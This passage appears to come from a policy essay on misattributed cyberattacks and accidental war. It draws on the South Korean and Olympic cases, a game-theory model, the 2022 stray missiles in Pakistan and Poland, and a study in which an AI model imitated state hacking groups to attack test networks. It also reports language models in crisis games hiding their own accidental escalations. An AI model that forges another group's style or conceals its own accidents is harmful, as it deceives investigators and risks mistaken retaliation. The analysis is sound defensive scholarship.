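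Rid and Buchanan want officials to use words that express how likely a conclusion is. If The Irish Times reported him accurately, Hamre did this by saying "perhaps" when he told Clinton that Iraq was a possibility. Without that word, Clinton would have heard a much stronger claim based on the same evidence.

### South Korea's Chinese address

At about 2 pm on 20 March 2013, computer networks failed at several South Korean banks. Malware also hit three broadcasters that day. It wiped hard disks, and officials first counted 32,000 affected computers. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon the month before and was threatening the South over its military exercises with the United States.

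The next day, South Korea's communications regulator announced that it had traced the attack to an internet address in China (Lim, 2013, *S. Korea tracks cyber attack to China, North still suspect*). Officials said the address did not identify the hackers, and the Chinese foreign ministry pointed out that hackers commonly use other countries' addresses. But the announcement increased suspicion of North Korea, because earlier attacks blamed on it had also been traced to China.

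A day later, the regulator withdrew the claim. The address belonged to a computer inside Nonghyup, one of the banks. The bank used it only on its internal network, but it happened to match a public address in China. In *SKorea misidentifies China as cyberattack origin* (Kim, 2013), an official blamed the rush to give the public details and said, "We were careless in our efforts to double-check and triple-check."

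The investigators corrected the mistake quickly because they could check the evidence at the bank, without help from Beijing. The correction was also easier because they had mistaken the location of a computer but had accused nobody. Withdrawing the claim was embarrassing but did not require an apology to a foreign government.

North Korea remained a suspect after the clue no longer held up. Outside experts disagreed at the time. One security executive told The Washington Times (2013) that the culprits were probably activists in China, while James Lewis, a cybersecurity scholar in Washington, called the evidence for every theory "flimsy". On 10 April, South Korean officials concluded that North Korea's military intelligence agency was responsible, according to AFP's *Probe says North Korea behind cyber attack* (2013).

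South Korea had better evidence by then. CBS News' *South Korea says North Korea behind computer crash in March* reported that the attackers had used 76 malicious programs, 30 of which had appeared in earlier attacks attributed to North Korea, and that investigators had traced 13 internet addresses to the country. So the first suspicion was probably right. But a wrong suspicion could also have persisted after its best clue was lost, because the political reasons for it had not changed.

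Telling Chinese and North Korean hackers apart is still difficult. The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government but Was It Really North Korea* (2025) discusses a more recent intrusion. The hacker appeared to be Chinese, but their computer was set to Korean time and their targets were typical of a North Korean group. North Korea might have hired Chinese contractors, or Chinese hackers might have been posing as North Koreans. Seoul concentrated on limiting the damage and did little to hold anyone accountable.

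### Planted clues at the Winter Olympics

In February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, and visitors could not print their tickets. Within days, different research teams had attributed the malware to Russia, China and North Korea.

The Russian security company Kaspersky found what looked like conclusive evidence against Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. A technical fingerprint in the malware matched Lazarus's earlier work perfectly and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's records. But when its researchers investigated at an affected site in South Korea, the motive and some of the methods did not fit Lazarus. They checked the fingerprint by hand and concluded that somebody had forged it, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018).

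Kaspersky announced this on 9 March, about a month after the opening ceremony. It said it was still unclear who was responsible, although some of the attackers' methods resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. In *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, security researchers at Cisco Talos also found the software evidence contradictory. They thought a firm answer would require traditional intelligence, and that the agencies holding it might be the least willing to share it.

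Unnamed American officials told *The Washington Post* in February 2018 that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was behind the attack. In October 2020, the British government said publicly that the GRU had tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers (ITV News, *UK exposes Russian military intelligence cyber attacks against Tokyo Olympics*, 2020). Moscow has denied such accusations. Kaspersky cleared the wrongly suspected group in about a month, but Britain did not publicly accuse the GRU until more than two and a half years after the attack.

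This case resembles the Cold War plot more closely than the others do, because a third party apparently planted evidence that could have turned South Korea against North Korea. The GRU need not have wanted a war in Korea, since avoiding blame would have been reason enough to plant the clues. But Seoul might have reacted to a convincing forgery in the same way whatever its purpose.

### Russian hackers on Iranian servers

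Turla, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, caused a different problem because the evidence pointing to Iran was real. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency reported that Turla had gained access to Iranian hackers' tools and infrastructure and used them to spy on its own targets, particularly in the Middle East. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly did not know about this.

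A victim who traced one of these intrusions could have found real Iranian malware and Iranian-controlled servers. Checking for forgery, which let Kaspersky correct its mistake, would not have helped. The investigator would also have had to find out who was using the tools at the time.

In 2017 the British agency reported that Turla was using two hacking tools called Neuron and Nautilus. By 2019 it had concluded that the tools were very likely Iranian in origin. This revision took intelligence agencies almost two years, even though they had far better sources than most victims have.

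The clues pointing to Belmark in the hypothetical blackout were genuine in the same way, so careful technicians could have confirmed them without learning who had cut the power.

### Why nobody retaliated with force

Investigators corrected these errors, and none of them led to a military response. This is some evidence that a mistaken suspicion is unlikely to lead to war. But the record is biased, because it includes only the misattributions that somebody corrected. If a government blamed the wrong state and nobody found out, the case would look like a successful attribution. The high rate of correction among known errors is therefore weak evidence of how many errors there are.

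Careful attribution deserves some of the credit. The Pentagon's doubts after the first week made a hasty response against Iraq less likely, and South Korean officials warned from the start that a Chinese address did not identify the hackers. But the South Koreans had announced that address before checking it properly, and several research teams accused the wrong country within days of the Olympic attack. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation, though in these cases investigators had time to correct their first mistakes.

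Low damage explains the absence of force better than government caution does. The intruders of 1998 did not reach classified systems. The South Korean banks had trouble for two to five days but reported no loss of customer records. The Olympic attack was disruptive, but its impact was limited. South Korea did not go to war even after it formally accused North Korea in April 2013, and Britain answered the GRU's Olympic operation with public condemnation. If governments don't use force when they are confident who the culprit is, their restraint after a mistaken suspicion doesn't show that they were being careful.

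If an attack did more damage, governments would put more people and money into the investigation, which should improve attribution, but their leaders would also be under more pressure to respond before it finished. The intent behind the damage might also be unclear. Rid and Buchanan note that a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. A government that already blamed a hostile rival would be tempted to see it as a warning or a failed attack.

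Luck also played a part. Kaspersky judged that Olympic Destroyer could have been devastating. During Solar Sunrise, the Pentagon had no plan for coordinating a response to a broad cyberattack, and the crisis with Iraq eased before the investigation ended. Two of the culprits lived where the FBI could search their homes, and the third lived in a friendly country.

The hackers also kept coming back for three weeks, so investigators could watch them and follow their connections. If the boys had stopped after the first few days, investigators would have had only old records, and the trail through Emirnet might have remained their best clue. An AI agent might finish its work in an afternoon and leave investigators with only such records.

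## A model of retaliation when the attacker is uncertain

The past cases don't show how sure a government should be of the culprit before it strikes. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) addresses this question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party has to anticipate the others. It examines how a government can deter cyberattacks it cannot trace with certainty.

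### One defender and several suspects

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for everything its investigators know, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

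The signal can mislead in three ways:

- **False alarm:** the defender sees an attack when nobody attacked. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate one.
- **Detection failure:** the defender misses a real attack. While Stuxnet was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage from within.
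- **Misidentification:** the defender notices the attack but blames the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues use Solar Sunrise as an example. They write that the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, which makes the suspicion of Iraq sound firmer than it does in Hamre's account.

The attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if it suffers retaliation. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party. If it retaliates against an innocent one, it gets y − 1, which is a loss because y is always below 1. The defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and avenge it. Each party knows its own potential gain, but the others can only estimate it.

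In equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An attacker therefore attacks only if x exceeds the *extra* risk of retaliation that attacking brings. If Arvia would strike Belmark 30% of the time after a Belmark attack and 10% of the time when nobody had attacked, attacking adds 20 percentage points to Belmark's risk, so Belmark attacks if x is above 0.2. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if y exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent.

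### Why one aggressive suspect emboldens the others

Suppose two states attack Arvia equally often and leave identical evidence. Each has a 50% chance of being responsible for any given attack. If one triples its attacks, the other's chance falls to 25%. Arvia becomes less willing to retaliate against the less active state, which then has less reason to refrain from attacking. Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

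This feedback has a limit. If every suspect doubles its attacks, none becomes more suspicious relative to the others, and each faces at least as much retaliation as before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium. In many models of crime waves, by contrast, extra crime overstretches the police, so the same town could settle at a high or a low crime rate.

When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker in their model imitate the others, it preferred to imitate the most aggressive ones. It also preferred those whose attacks are easiest to detect and identify, because the defender finds evidence against them convincing. Russia disguised itself as North Korea at the Winter Olympics, which fits this result. A hacker who only wants to escape blame may therefore frame the state that the victim most distrusts.

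### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose source is easy to identify. But detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken deterrence, even though governments usually assume that better attribution deters attackers.

In one of the paper's examples, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it notices look Israeli, while half of the Saudi ones look Israeli and half look unmistakably Saudi. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates against whichever country the evidence points to.

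Iran then improves its detection and catches the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has a 62% chance of being Israeli, so Iran is not sure enough to retaliate against either country. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of its extra attacks look Israeli, which lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after Israeli-looking attacks too, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

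Very good evidence can also lead to more attacks. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in only some of its attacks. When the code is missing, they become more inclined to suspect a false alarm. In the paper's example, this makes the United States less willing to retaliate on weaker evidence, and North Korea attacks at one opportunity in three instead of one in four.

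A government can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In another example, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If the defender commits in advance, its best policy is to ignore weak evidence and retaliate three times in four after strong evidence. The attacker then attacks less often. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the three researchers recommended that American policymakers likewise hit back hard when an attack's origins are clear and hold back when they are not.

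### How sure a leader should be

The defender's choice in the model comes down to a simple rule. Suppose that a strike gains b if the accused state is guilty and costs c if it is innocent, both compared with waiting. If the probability of guilt is q, the strike is worth qb − (1 − q)c on average. This is positive only when

q > c/(b + c).

If a mistaken strike costs three times what a correct one gains, the leader should be more than 75% sure. If it costs 99 times as much, the leader should be more than 99% sure. (In the model's terms, b is y and c is 1 − y, so the threshold is 1 − y.)

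The gain might come from stopping an attack in progress, discouraging the next one or satisfying a public that wants revenge. Against a nuclear rival, c must include the chance that an innocent state responds with missiles. A guilty state might also fire back, which lowers b. If b is zero or less, the strike isn't justified even when the state's guilt is certain.

### What cheap imitation does to the evidence

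Suppose Arvia suffers another cyberattack. Before examining the evidence, its analysts think there is a 60% chance that Belmark is responsible, a 30% chance that a third party is, and a 10% chance that the cause was an AI accident. They then find malware and methods typical of Belmark's hackers. How much this should change their minds depends on how likely such evidence would be under each of the three explanations.

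| Suspect | Probability before the evidence | Chance of leaving it if imitation is hard | Chance of leaving it if imitation is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmark | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Third party | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| AI accident | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with evidence, multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the chance that it would produce the evidence. If imitation is hard, the results are 0.48 for Belmark, 0.03 for a third party and 0.01 for an accident. Belmark's share of the total is 0.48/0.52, or about 92%. If imitation is easy, they are 0.48, 0.21 and 0.05, and Belmark's share falls to 0.48/0.74, or about 65%.

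With a threshold of 75%, Arvia should retaliate if imitation is hard but not if it is easy. The evidence is the same in both cases, and Belmark is no less likely to have left it when imitation is easy. But other suspects are then much more likely to leave it too, so it raises the probability of Belmark's guilt by only five points.

A leader who hasn't noticed the change will still put the probability that Belmark is guilty at 92%, and will strike. If b is 1 and c is 3, he expects the strike to gain about 0.7 on average, but it will actually lose about 0.4. His analysts may have identified the malware perfectly, but they mistakenly rely on experience from a time when copying another group's style took skill and effort.

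An AI accident could leave such evidence without anyone trying to deceive Arvia. The agent might use the same public tools as Belmark's hackers, or methods it had learned from published reports about them. Lohn warns that attribution may become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or if AI can attack in someone else's style. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tests the second possibility by experiment. Lohn thinks AI's overall effect on attribution is unclear, because AI could also help investigators analyse large amounts of complicated evidence.

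Easier imitation could also change Arvia's starting probabilities, because in the model third parties attack more often when they can more easily make their attacks look like Belmark's. If this moved the starting probabilities to 50% for Belmark and 40% for a third party, the probability that Belmark was guilty, given the same evidence, would be only about 55%.

### What another day of investigation is worth

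The 2020 model has one signal and one decision, so the defender never has to choose between striking now and waiting to learn more. A simple extension can show the value of waiting. It keeps b at 1 and c at 3, and assumes that another day of investigation has an even chance of proving who attacked.

When imitation is hard, Belmark is responsible for 12 out of every 13 attacks that leave this evidence. Immediate retaliation for all 13 attacks gains 12 from the justified strikes and loses 3 from the mistaken one. Waiting a day would prevent half of the mistaken strikes, which reduces the loss by 1.5 on average, but it would also delay the 12 justified strikes. So waiting is worthwhile only if a day's delay reduces the gain from a justified strike by less than an eighth.

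When imitation is easy, Belmark is responsible for only 24 out of every 37 such attacks. If Arvia retaliates immediately after every attack, it gains 24 and loses 39. If it instead waits and strikes only with proof, it makes about 12 justified strikes and no mistaken ones. Waiting is better even if the delay removes most of each strike's value.

A leader who wrongly believes that imitation is still hard will also undervalue the investigation. If he thinks a day's delay would reduce the gain by a fifth, he will strike immediately, although he should wait.

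How much harm a delay does depends on what the strike is meant to achieve. If it would stop an attack that is still spreading, waiting even a day could matter a great deal. If the damage is already done and the aim is to punish Belmark or deter it from trying again, Arvia can usually do that next week. Waiting is less useful if the investigators have run out of leads.

### Accidents and missing suspects

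The model is about deterring people who choose to attack. An AI agent that gets into a power grid by accident has not weighed the risk of retaliation, so the threat of it can't deter the agent. At most, the threat might persuade governments and companies to supervise their agents more carefully.

Mathematically, such an accident resembles a false alarm, because it produces evidence of an attack when none of the suspects chose to attack. The paper's result on false alarms therefore implies that more AI accidents would weaken deterrence, because each incident would be less convincing evidence against any suspect and deliberate attackers would have less to fear.

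Baliga and colleagues discuss a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. They object that a server's location is weak evidence, and that acting on it more aggressively raises the risk of punishing the innocent. AI accidents strengthen this objection, since an AI agent can pass through servers in a country whose government doesn't know the agent exists.

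Attackers might also disguise sabotage as an accident. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models operations like Stuxnet, in which the victim blames its own incompetence for the damage. This disguise works less well as the victim comes to expect it. Arvia could likewise learn to discount evidence that hackers can easily forge, but it might make its most dangerous mistake before it has learned.

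The defender in the 2020 model also knows who all the suspects are. If Arvia's analysts hadn't thought of an AI accident, they would have put Belmark's guilt at about 70% instead of 65%. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026) studies a more abstract problem, in which an agent that wants to survive has found another agent and must decide whether to strike it without knowing who else is out there. In one example, the other agent is a known aggressor. Over a short horizon, striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the probability that an unseen agent intervenes is at most 44.5%. Over 200 steps, the limit is 3.9%. These figures don't carry over to Arvia, because Dam's agent strikes to survive rather than to punish, but in both cases not knowing who else could be involved can weaken the case for a strike.

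### Leaders under pressure

Real leaders may not reason like the model's defender, and exercises such as RAND's give some idea of what officials do instead. People often attribute a rival's behaviour to its character and overlook accidents, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found this habit in language models playing simulated nuclear crises. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of 21 games. The models never told their opponents that their own accidents were unintended, and they interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate. This is evidence about language models rather than presidents, but a president with the same habit would start with too low an estimate of the probability of an AI accident.

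Domestic pressure can also lower the threshold. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) includes a penalty for doing nothing, such as the public outcry when Washington was slow to respond to the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016. The victim in that paper's model is unsure whether blame would hurt the attacker, rather than who attacked, but the same penalty fits the rule for retaliation. If a leader faces a penalty of n for inaction, the threshold falls to (c − n)/(b + c). With b at 1 and c at 3, an n of 0.5 lowers it from 75% to 62.5%. A leader who correctly puts the probability of Belmark's guilt at 65% would then retaliate, but would not do so without the domestic pressure.

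Requiring several governments to agree might offset some of this pressure. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) compares voting rules for an alliance that decides jointly whether to retaliate. In simulations with four members, sole control by one member performed worst, and a majority threshold usually gave the best balance between punishing real attacks and avoiding mistaken retaliation. For example, suppose each member votes to retaliate 80% of the time when the accused is guilty and 20% of the time when it is innocent. If retaliation requires three votes, the alliance retaliates against the guilty 82% of the time and the innocent less than 3% of the time. But this assumes that members err independently, which Aambø considers highly unlikely in practice. If all four rely on the same forged clue, requiring more votes adds very little protection.

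### What the accused state can say or do

In the 2020 model, the accused state cannot respond. This partly explains why giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence in the model. It also means the model omits the last step of a catalytic war, in which the innocent state retaliates.

Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could sometimes stop a conflict from spreading. If Belmark couldn't tell who had cut the power to its capital, it might not retaliate. But this works only if Arvia's strike is hard to trace, and a government that retaliates to deter future attacks usually wants its target to know who retaliated.

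*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) describes how a single misread action can start a long period of conflict between two parties who would both prefer peace. The danger is greater when neither knows what the other has seen. In a repeated version of the model, such conflicts can remain fairly common even when misperceptions become very rare.

Talking might help, but game theorists distinguish statements backed by some proof from "cheap talk", meaning unverifiable statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker with unverifiable claims about its power to retaliate. A wrongly accused state has a harder task, because a guilty state would also deny responsibility. Belmark's denial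 would be more useful if it came with evidence Arvia could check, such as the records of the rented servers.

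## Two stray missiles of 2022, in Pakistan and Poland

Twice in 2022, a government found a foreign missile on its soil and had to decide whether it was an attack. In March, an Indian missile crashed in Pakistan, which knew who had fired it but had to work out why. In November, while Russia was bombarding neighbouring Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Poland, which didn't know who had fired it. Neither incident involved AI, but both show how states react when an accident looks like an attack.

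### The Indian missile

At 6:43 pm on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force picked up a fast-moving object over northern India. It flew 70 to 80 kilometres inside India and then turned sharply towards the border, according to CASS's *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*. It crossed 124 kilometres of Pakistan in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, at about 2,000 kilometres an hour, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. Airliners were using the same altitudes at the time. The crash damaged some property but killed nobody.

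The object was a BrahMos, a nuclear-capable supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The next day, Pakistan's military spokesman, Babar Iftikhar, said it was probably a missile but "certainly unarmed", as Dawn (2022) reported. He said the air force had tracked it from near the Indian town of Sirsa. He protested strongly but made no claim about India's purpose, which he said was for the Indians to explain. Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, was more suspicious and asked on Twitter whether the launch was inadvertent or "something more intentional", according to The Defense Post (2022).

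India said nothing in public until 11 March, when its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). India's defence minister later told parliament that officials had learned only afterwards that the missile had landed in Pakistan, according to FORCE's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan*. Pakistan had described the crash publicly on 10 March, so this might explain a few hours of silence, but not the extra day India took to reply.

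Since 2005, an agreement between India and Pakistan has required each to give the other at least 72 hours' notice of a ballistic missile test, according to *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022). It did not apply to this launch, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and the launch was not a test. Extending the agreement to cruise missiles would not have been enough, because India could not have given advance notice of an accident. Pakistan needed a warning after the launch, of the kind that the American–Soviet agreement of 1971 requires for some unexplained nuclear incidents.

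### How close Pakistan came to firing back

Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment indicated that something was amiss, according to Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). According to NDTV's account of the same report, India did not use the direct hotline between the two armies' top commanders. Its air force officials instead moved to shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches. This was sensible, but Pakistan had no way to know about it without a call.

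Bloomberg's account rests on unnamed sources, and preparing a missile is not the same as deciding to fire it. Pakistan publicly condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation (Gluck, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*). If Bloomberg is right, though, Pakistan could have had much less time to decide than the two days India took to admit the accident. Pakistan's own analysts prevented a strike without help from India.

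Their suspicion that something was wrong is understandable, because a single missile without a warhead had landed away from any sensitive installation and nothing had followed it. The strategists who doubted catalytic war had made the same argument about a lone nuclear explosion.

India later changed its explanation. In August 2022, the air force said an inquiry had found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them (TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*). According to the air force's court filing, reported by The Economic Times, the missiles' "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box when a launcher was about to move by road. One dismissed officer went to court and blamed two others for overriding on-screen safety warnings, but the air force rejected his account.

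The "technical malfunction" was therefore at least partly human error. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already complained about "simplistic explanations" on 12 March, in *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022). It demanded a joint investigation and asked whether India's armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. When India announced the dismissals, Pakistan rejected the Indian inquiry and again asked for a joint one. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* still disputed that the firing was accidental after the Indian air force filed its findings in March 2024.

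An AI company explaining what its agent did would face a similar problem. Its first account would probably be incomplete, and a government that already distrusted the company's home country could treat each correction as evidence of a cover-up.

### Poland, hour by hour

On 15 November 2022, Russia fired 96 missiles and drones at Ukraine, by the Ukrainian air force's count. That afternoon, a missile hit a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so a deliberate Russian strike could have drawn the United States into the war.

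The table gives the sequence in Polish time. The times of the news agency's reports come from The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, which doesn't give a time zone. They are assumed to be in American Eastern time, six hours behind Poland.

| Time in Poland | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 November, about 15:40 | The missile hits Przewodów and kills two men. |
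| Shortly before 20:00 | The Associated Press (AP) quotes a senior US intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles crossed into Poland. |
| Evening | The Pentagon says it cannot confirm the reports. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says "Russian missiles hit Poland". Russia denies it. |
| Late evening | Poland's foreign ministry calls the missile Russian-made. President Andrzej Duda says there is no evidence of who fired it. |
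| Night | President Biden, at a summit in Bali, says a Russian attack appears unlikely. |
| 16 November, shortly after 06:00 | AP warns newsrooms that three US officials contradict its story. |
| About 12:30 to 13:30 | NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, says a Ukrainian air defence missile was the likely cause. |
| During the day | Duda calls this "highly probable". |
| Evening | AP replaces its story with a correction. Zelenskyy asks for access to the site and to his partners' data. |

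After NATO's ambassadors met, Stoltenberg said the alliance had no indication that the explosion was a deliberate attack or that Russia was preparing to attack NATO. He added that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because of its war against Ukraine (NATO, 2022). The correction therefore came about 17 hours after AP's report and 21 hours after the explosion.

Polish prosecutors confirmed NATO's preliminary finding in September 2023. They concluded that a Ukrainian S-300 air defence missile had gone out of control, and said Ukraine had not cooperated with the investigation.

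### How the wrong answer spread

AP's mistake began when a reporter, James LaPorta, passed on the official's claim in an internal chat and said that a senior colleague had vetted the source. One editor asked whether they needed confirmation from a second source or from Poland, and another replied that the vetting was enough. AP sent its alert within ten minutes of LaPorta's first message, according to Media Confidential (2022), which relays an investigation by the news site Semafor. The senior colleague had approved the source in the past but had never seen this tip.

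AP later dismissed LaPorta. Its rules normally require a second source but allow exceptions when the source is authoritative and the details leave no question of accuracy (Bauder, 2022, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*).

Reuters repeated the claim and cited AP. Minutes after AP's alert, Fox News quoted a "senior U.S. official" of its own. To viewers, this looked like independent confirmation, but AP's and Fox's officials may have relied on the same early assessment, or even been the same person. Aambø's warning about allies who all rely on the same clue also applies to news reports.

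Poland's description of the missile was accurate but easy to misread. Both Russia and Ukraine used the Soviet-designed S-300, so the wreckage showed what the weapon was but not who had fired it. The Spokesman-Review notes that a CNN update reported Poland's confirmation of a "Russian-made missile" without mentioning that Ukraine used such weapons too. The hacking tool in Arvia's power grid was similarly hard to trace to its user.

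Zelenskyy took longer to accept the finding. On 16 November, he said he had no doubt that the missile was not Ukrainian, but the next day he said he didn't know what had happened. In 2025, an interviewer asked Duda whether Zelenskyy had pressed him to say the missile was Russian. Duda replied, "you could say that", and said he saw it as an attempt to bring Poland into the war.

Zelenskyy may have believed what his officers told him. But his country stood to gain from a NATO intervention, like the hard-pressed country in Kahn's example, and a government in that position can insist on the wrong explanation for a real accident instead of staging an attack.

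Russia truthfully denied the strike and correctly identified the debris in published photographs as parts of an S-300. But Western governments had little reason to trust Moscow, and relied instead on the correction from Washington and NATO. An accused state may be cleared sooner if its accuser's allies have the evidence.

### Luck and judgment

Many analysts credit luck for the peaceful outcome of the BrahMos launch. An article carried by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, stressed that not much had happened "this time". In The National Interest's *Lucky Break*, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists discussed how luck and institutional failures affect a country's ability to control escalation. South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia* warns that a failure to use the hotline could have worse consequences during a conflict.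 In 2023 the Indian government's lawyer told a court that the misfire could have led to "a situation of war" (The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

Short warning time is another concern, since a missile from India could reach Pakistan's capital in five to ten minutes, according to *Scientific American*. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* argues that fast missiles that might carry either conventional or nuclear warheads leave leaders too little time to deliberate. If India had misfired the same missile during the fighting of 2025, Pakistan would have had much less reason to suspect an accident.

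Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, was more reassuring. It praised both governments for their maturity and prudence, and thought the launch was highly unlikely to bring them closer to conflict within a year. Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, similarly praised the Polish authorities for taking the time to find out what had happened before making accusations.

Both views are partly right. Where the missiles landed was a matter of luck, and if the BrahMos had hit an airliner, a diplomatic protest could have become a crisis over hundreds of deaths. But Pakistan assessed the launch instead of retaliating immediately, and Poland consulted its allies even after it had summoned the Russian ambassador and raised the readiness of some military units. These choices broke the fourth link of the chain, though the limited damage made them easier.

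The record of stray missiles is less biased than the record of corrected cyber misattributions, because a stray missile that started a war would be famous unless the victim never learned it was an accident. Several missiles or missile fragments from the war in Ukraine have also landed in Moldova without starting another war, although Moldova is a small country outside NATO and had little ability to retaliate.

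### What a cyber incident would lack

Within minutes, Pakistan's radar showed where the missile was coming from. Pakistan placed the launch near Sirsa and Bloomberg placed it at Ambala, but nobody doubted that it came from India. A network intrusion has no flight path to track, so investigators have only clues such as the South Korean bank's IP address, which was mistaken for a Chinese one.

Pakistan could also see that the incident was over. Once the missile had crashed and no others had followed, it risked little by waiting. Arvia's engineers, by contrast, could restore the power and still not know whether the intruder remained elsewhere in the grid. Arvia's leaders might then strike early to try to stop a second blackout, even if their evidence about the first was poor.

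The war next to Poland made Russia the obvious suspect, but it also made an accident plausible. Two weeks before the explosion in Przewodów, Ukrainian air defences hit a Russian missile, which then crashed in a Moldovan village. Officials had a recent example of the fighting crossing a border by accident. Investigators will have no such example when an AI agent first disrupts a foreign power grid by accident.

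The other restraints might still apply in a cyber incident. An intrusion may do little damage or a great deal, and it may happen in a calm week or during a mobilisation. The victim may also have an ally with good intelligence. But Poland's allies already had forces watching the region because of the war, whereas few governments watch the networks of a software company in a neutral country. The best evidence would probably be in the company's own records, and the ally might not know which company to ask.

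Cyber evidence is easier to share than a crash site because digital records can be copied exactly. Poland had a single crash site and, according to reports on 21 November, would not give Ukraine access to the investigation. Arvia, Belmark and a neutral laboratory could all examine copies of the same files without disturbing the originals. Arvia might still refuse to share them, because they could reveal weaknesses in its grid or how its intelligence services work. The copies would also be only as reliable as the originals, which an intruder can delete or alter much more easily than it can remove missile wreckage from a field.

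## An experiment with AI agents that imitate state hacking groups

Investigators who have little evidence besides digital records depend heavily on the attackers' habits, known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Those habits identify a group only if they are hard for others to copy. In *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026), Francesco Balassone and ten colleagues tested whether an AI model could copy them.

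"APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled hacking group, usually working for a state. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a profile of each known group, listing the techniques that investigators have seen it use. The researchers gave five of these profiles to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, and had it attack as each group in turn. Three of the groups were Russian, one was Chinese, and the fifth was Lazarus, the North Korean group framed for the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

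### Ten break-ins and ten failures

Each imitated group attacked two test networks, once against each of two AI defenders, for a total of 20 runs. One network modelled a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, the military range, modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them.

All ten attacks on the company succeeded, and the agents took full control of 2 to 12 machines each time. All ten attacks on the military range failed or ended in stalemate. In one of those, the attacker got into two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended.

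The layout of the network affected who won, but the imitated group and the choice of defender did not. Firewalls divided the military range into separate parts and stopped the agents near the entrance, whereas the company's network had few internal barriers. The company's security tools still had their preset passwords, and defenders who changed these in their 30 minutes of preparation limited the damage. The effect of network layout is the most encouraging result for a country like Arvia, because a well-divided network could stop the chain of events at its first step even if nobody could tell who was attacking.

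### What a match of 55–80% means

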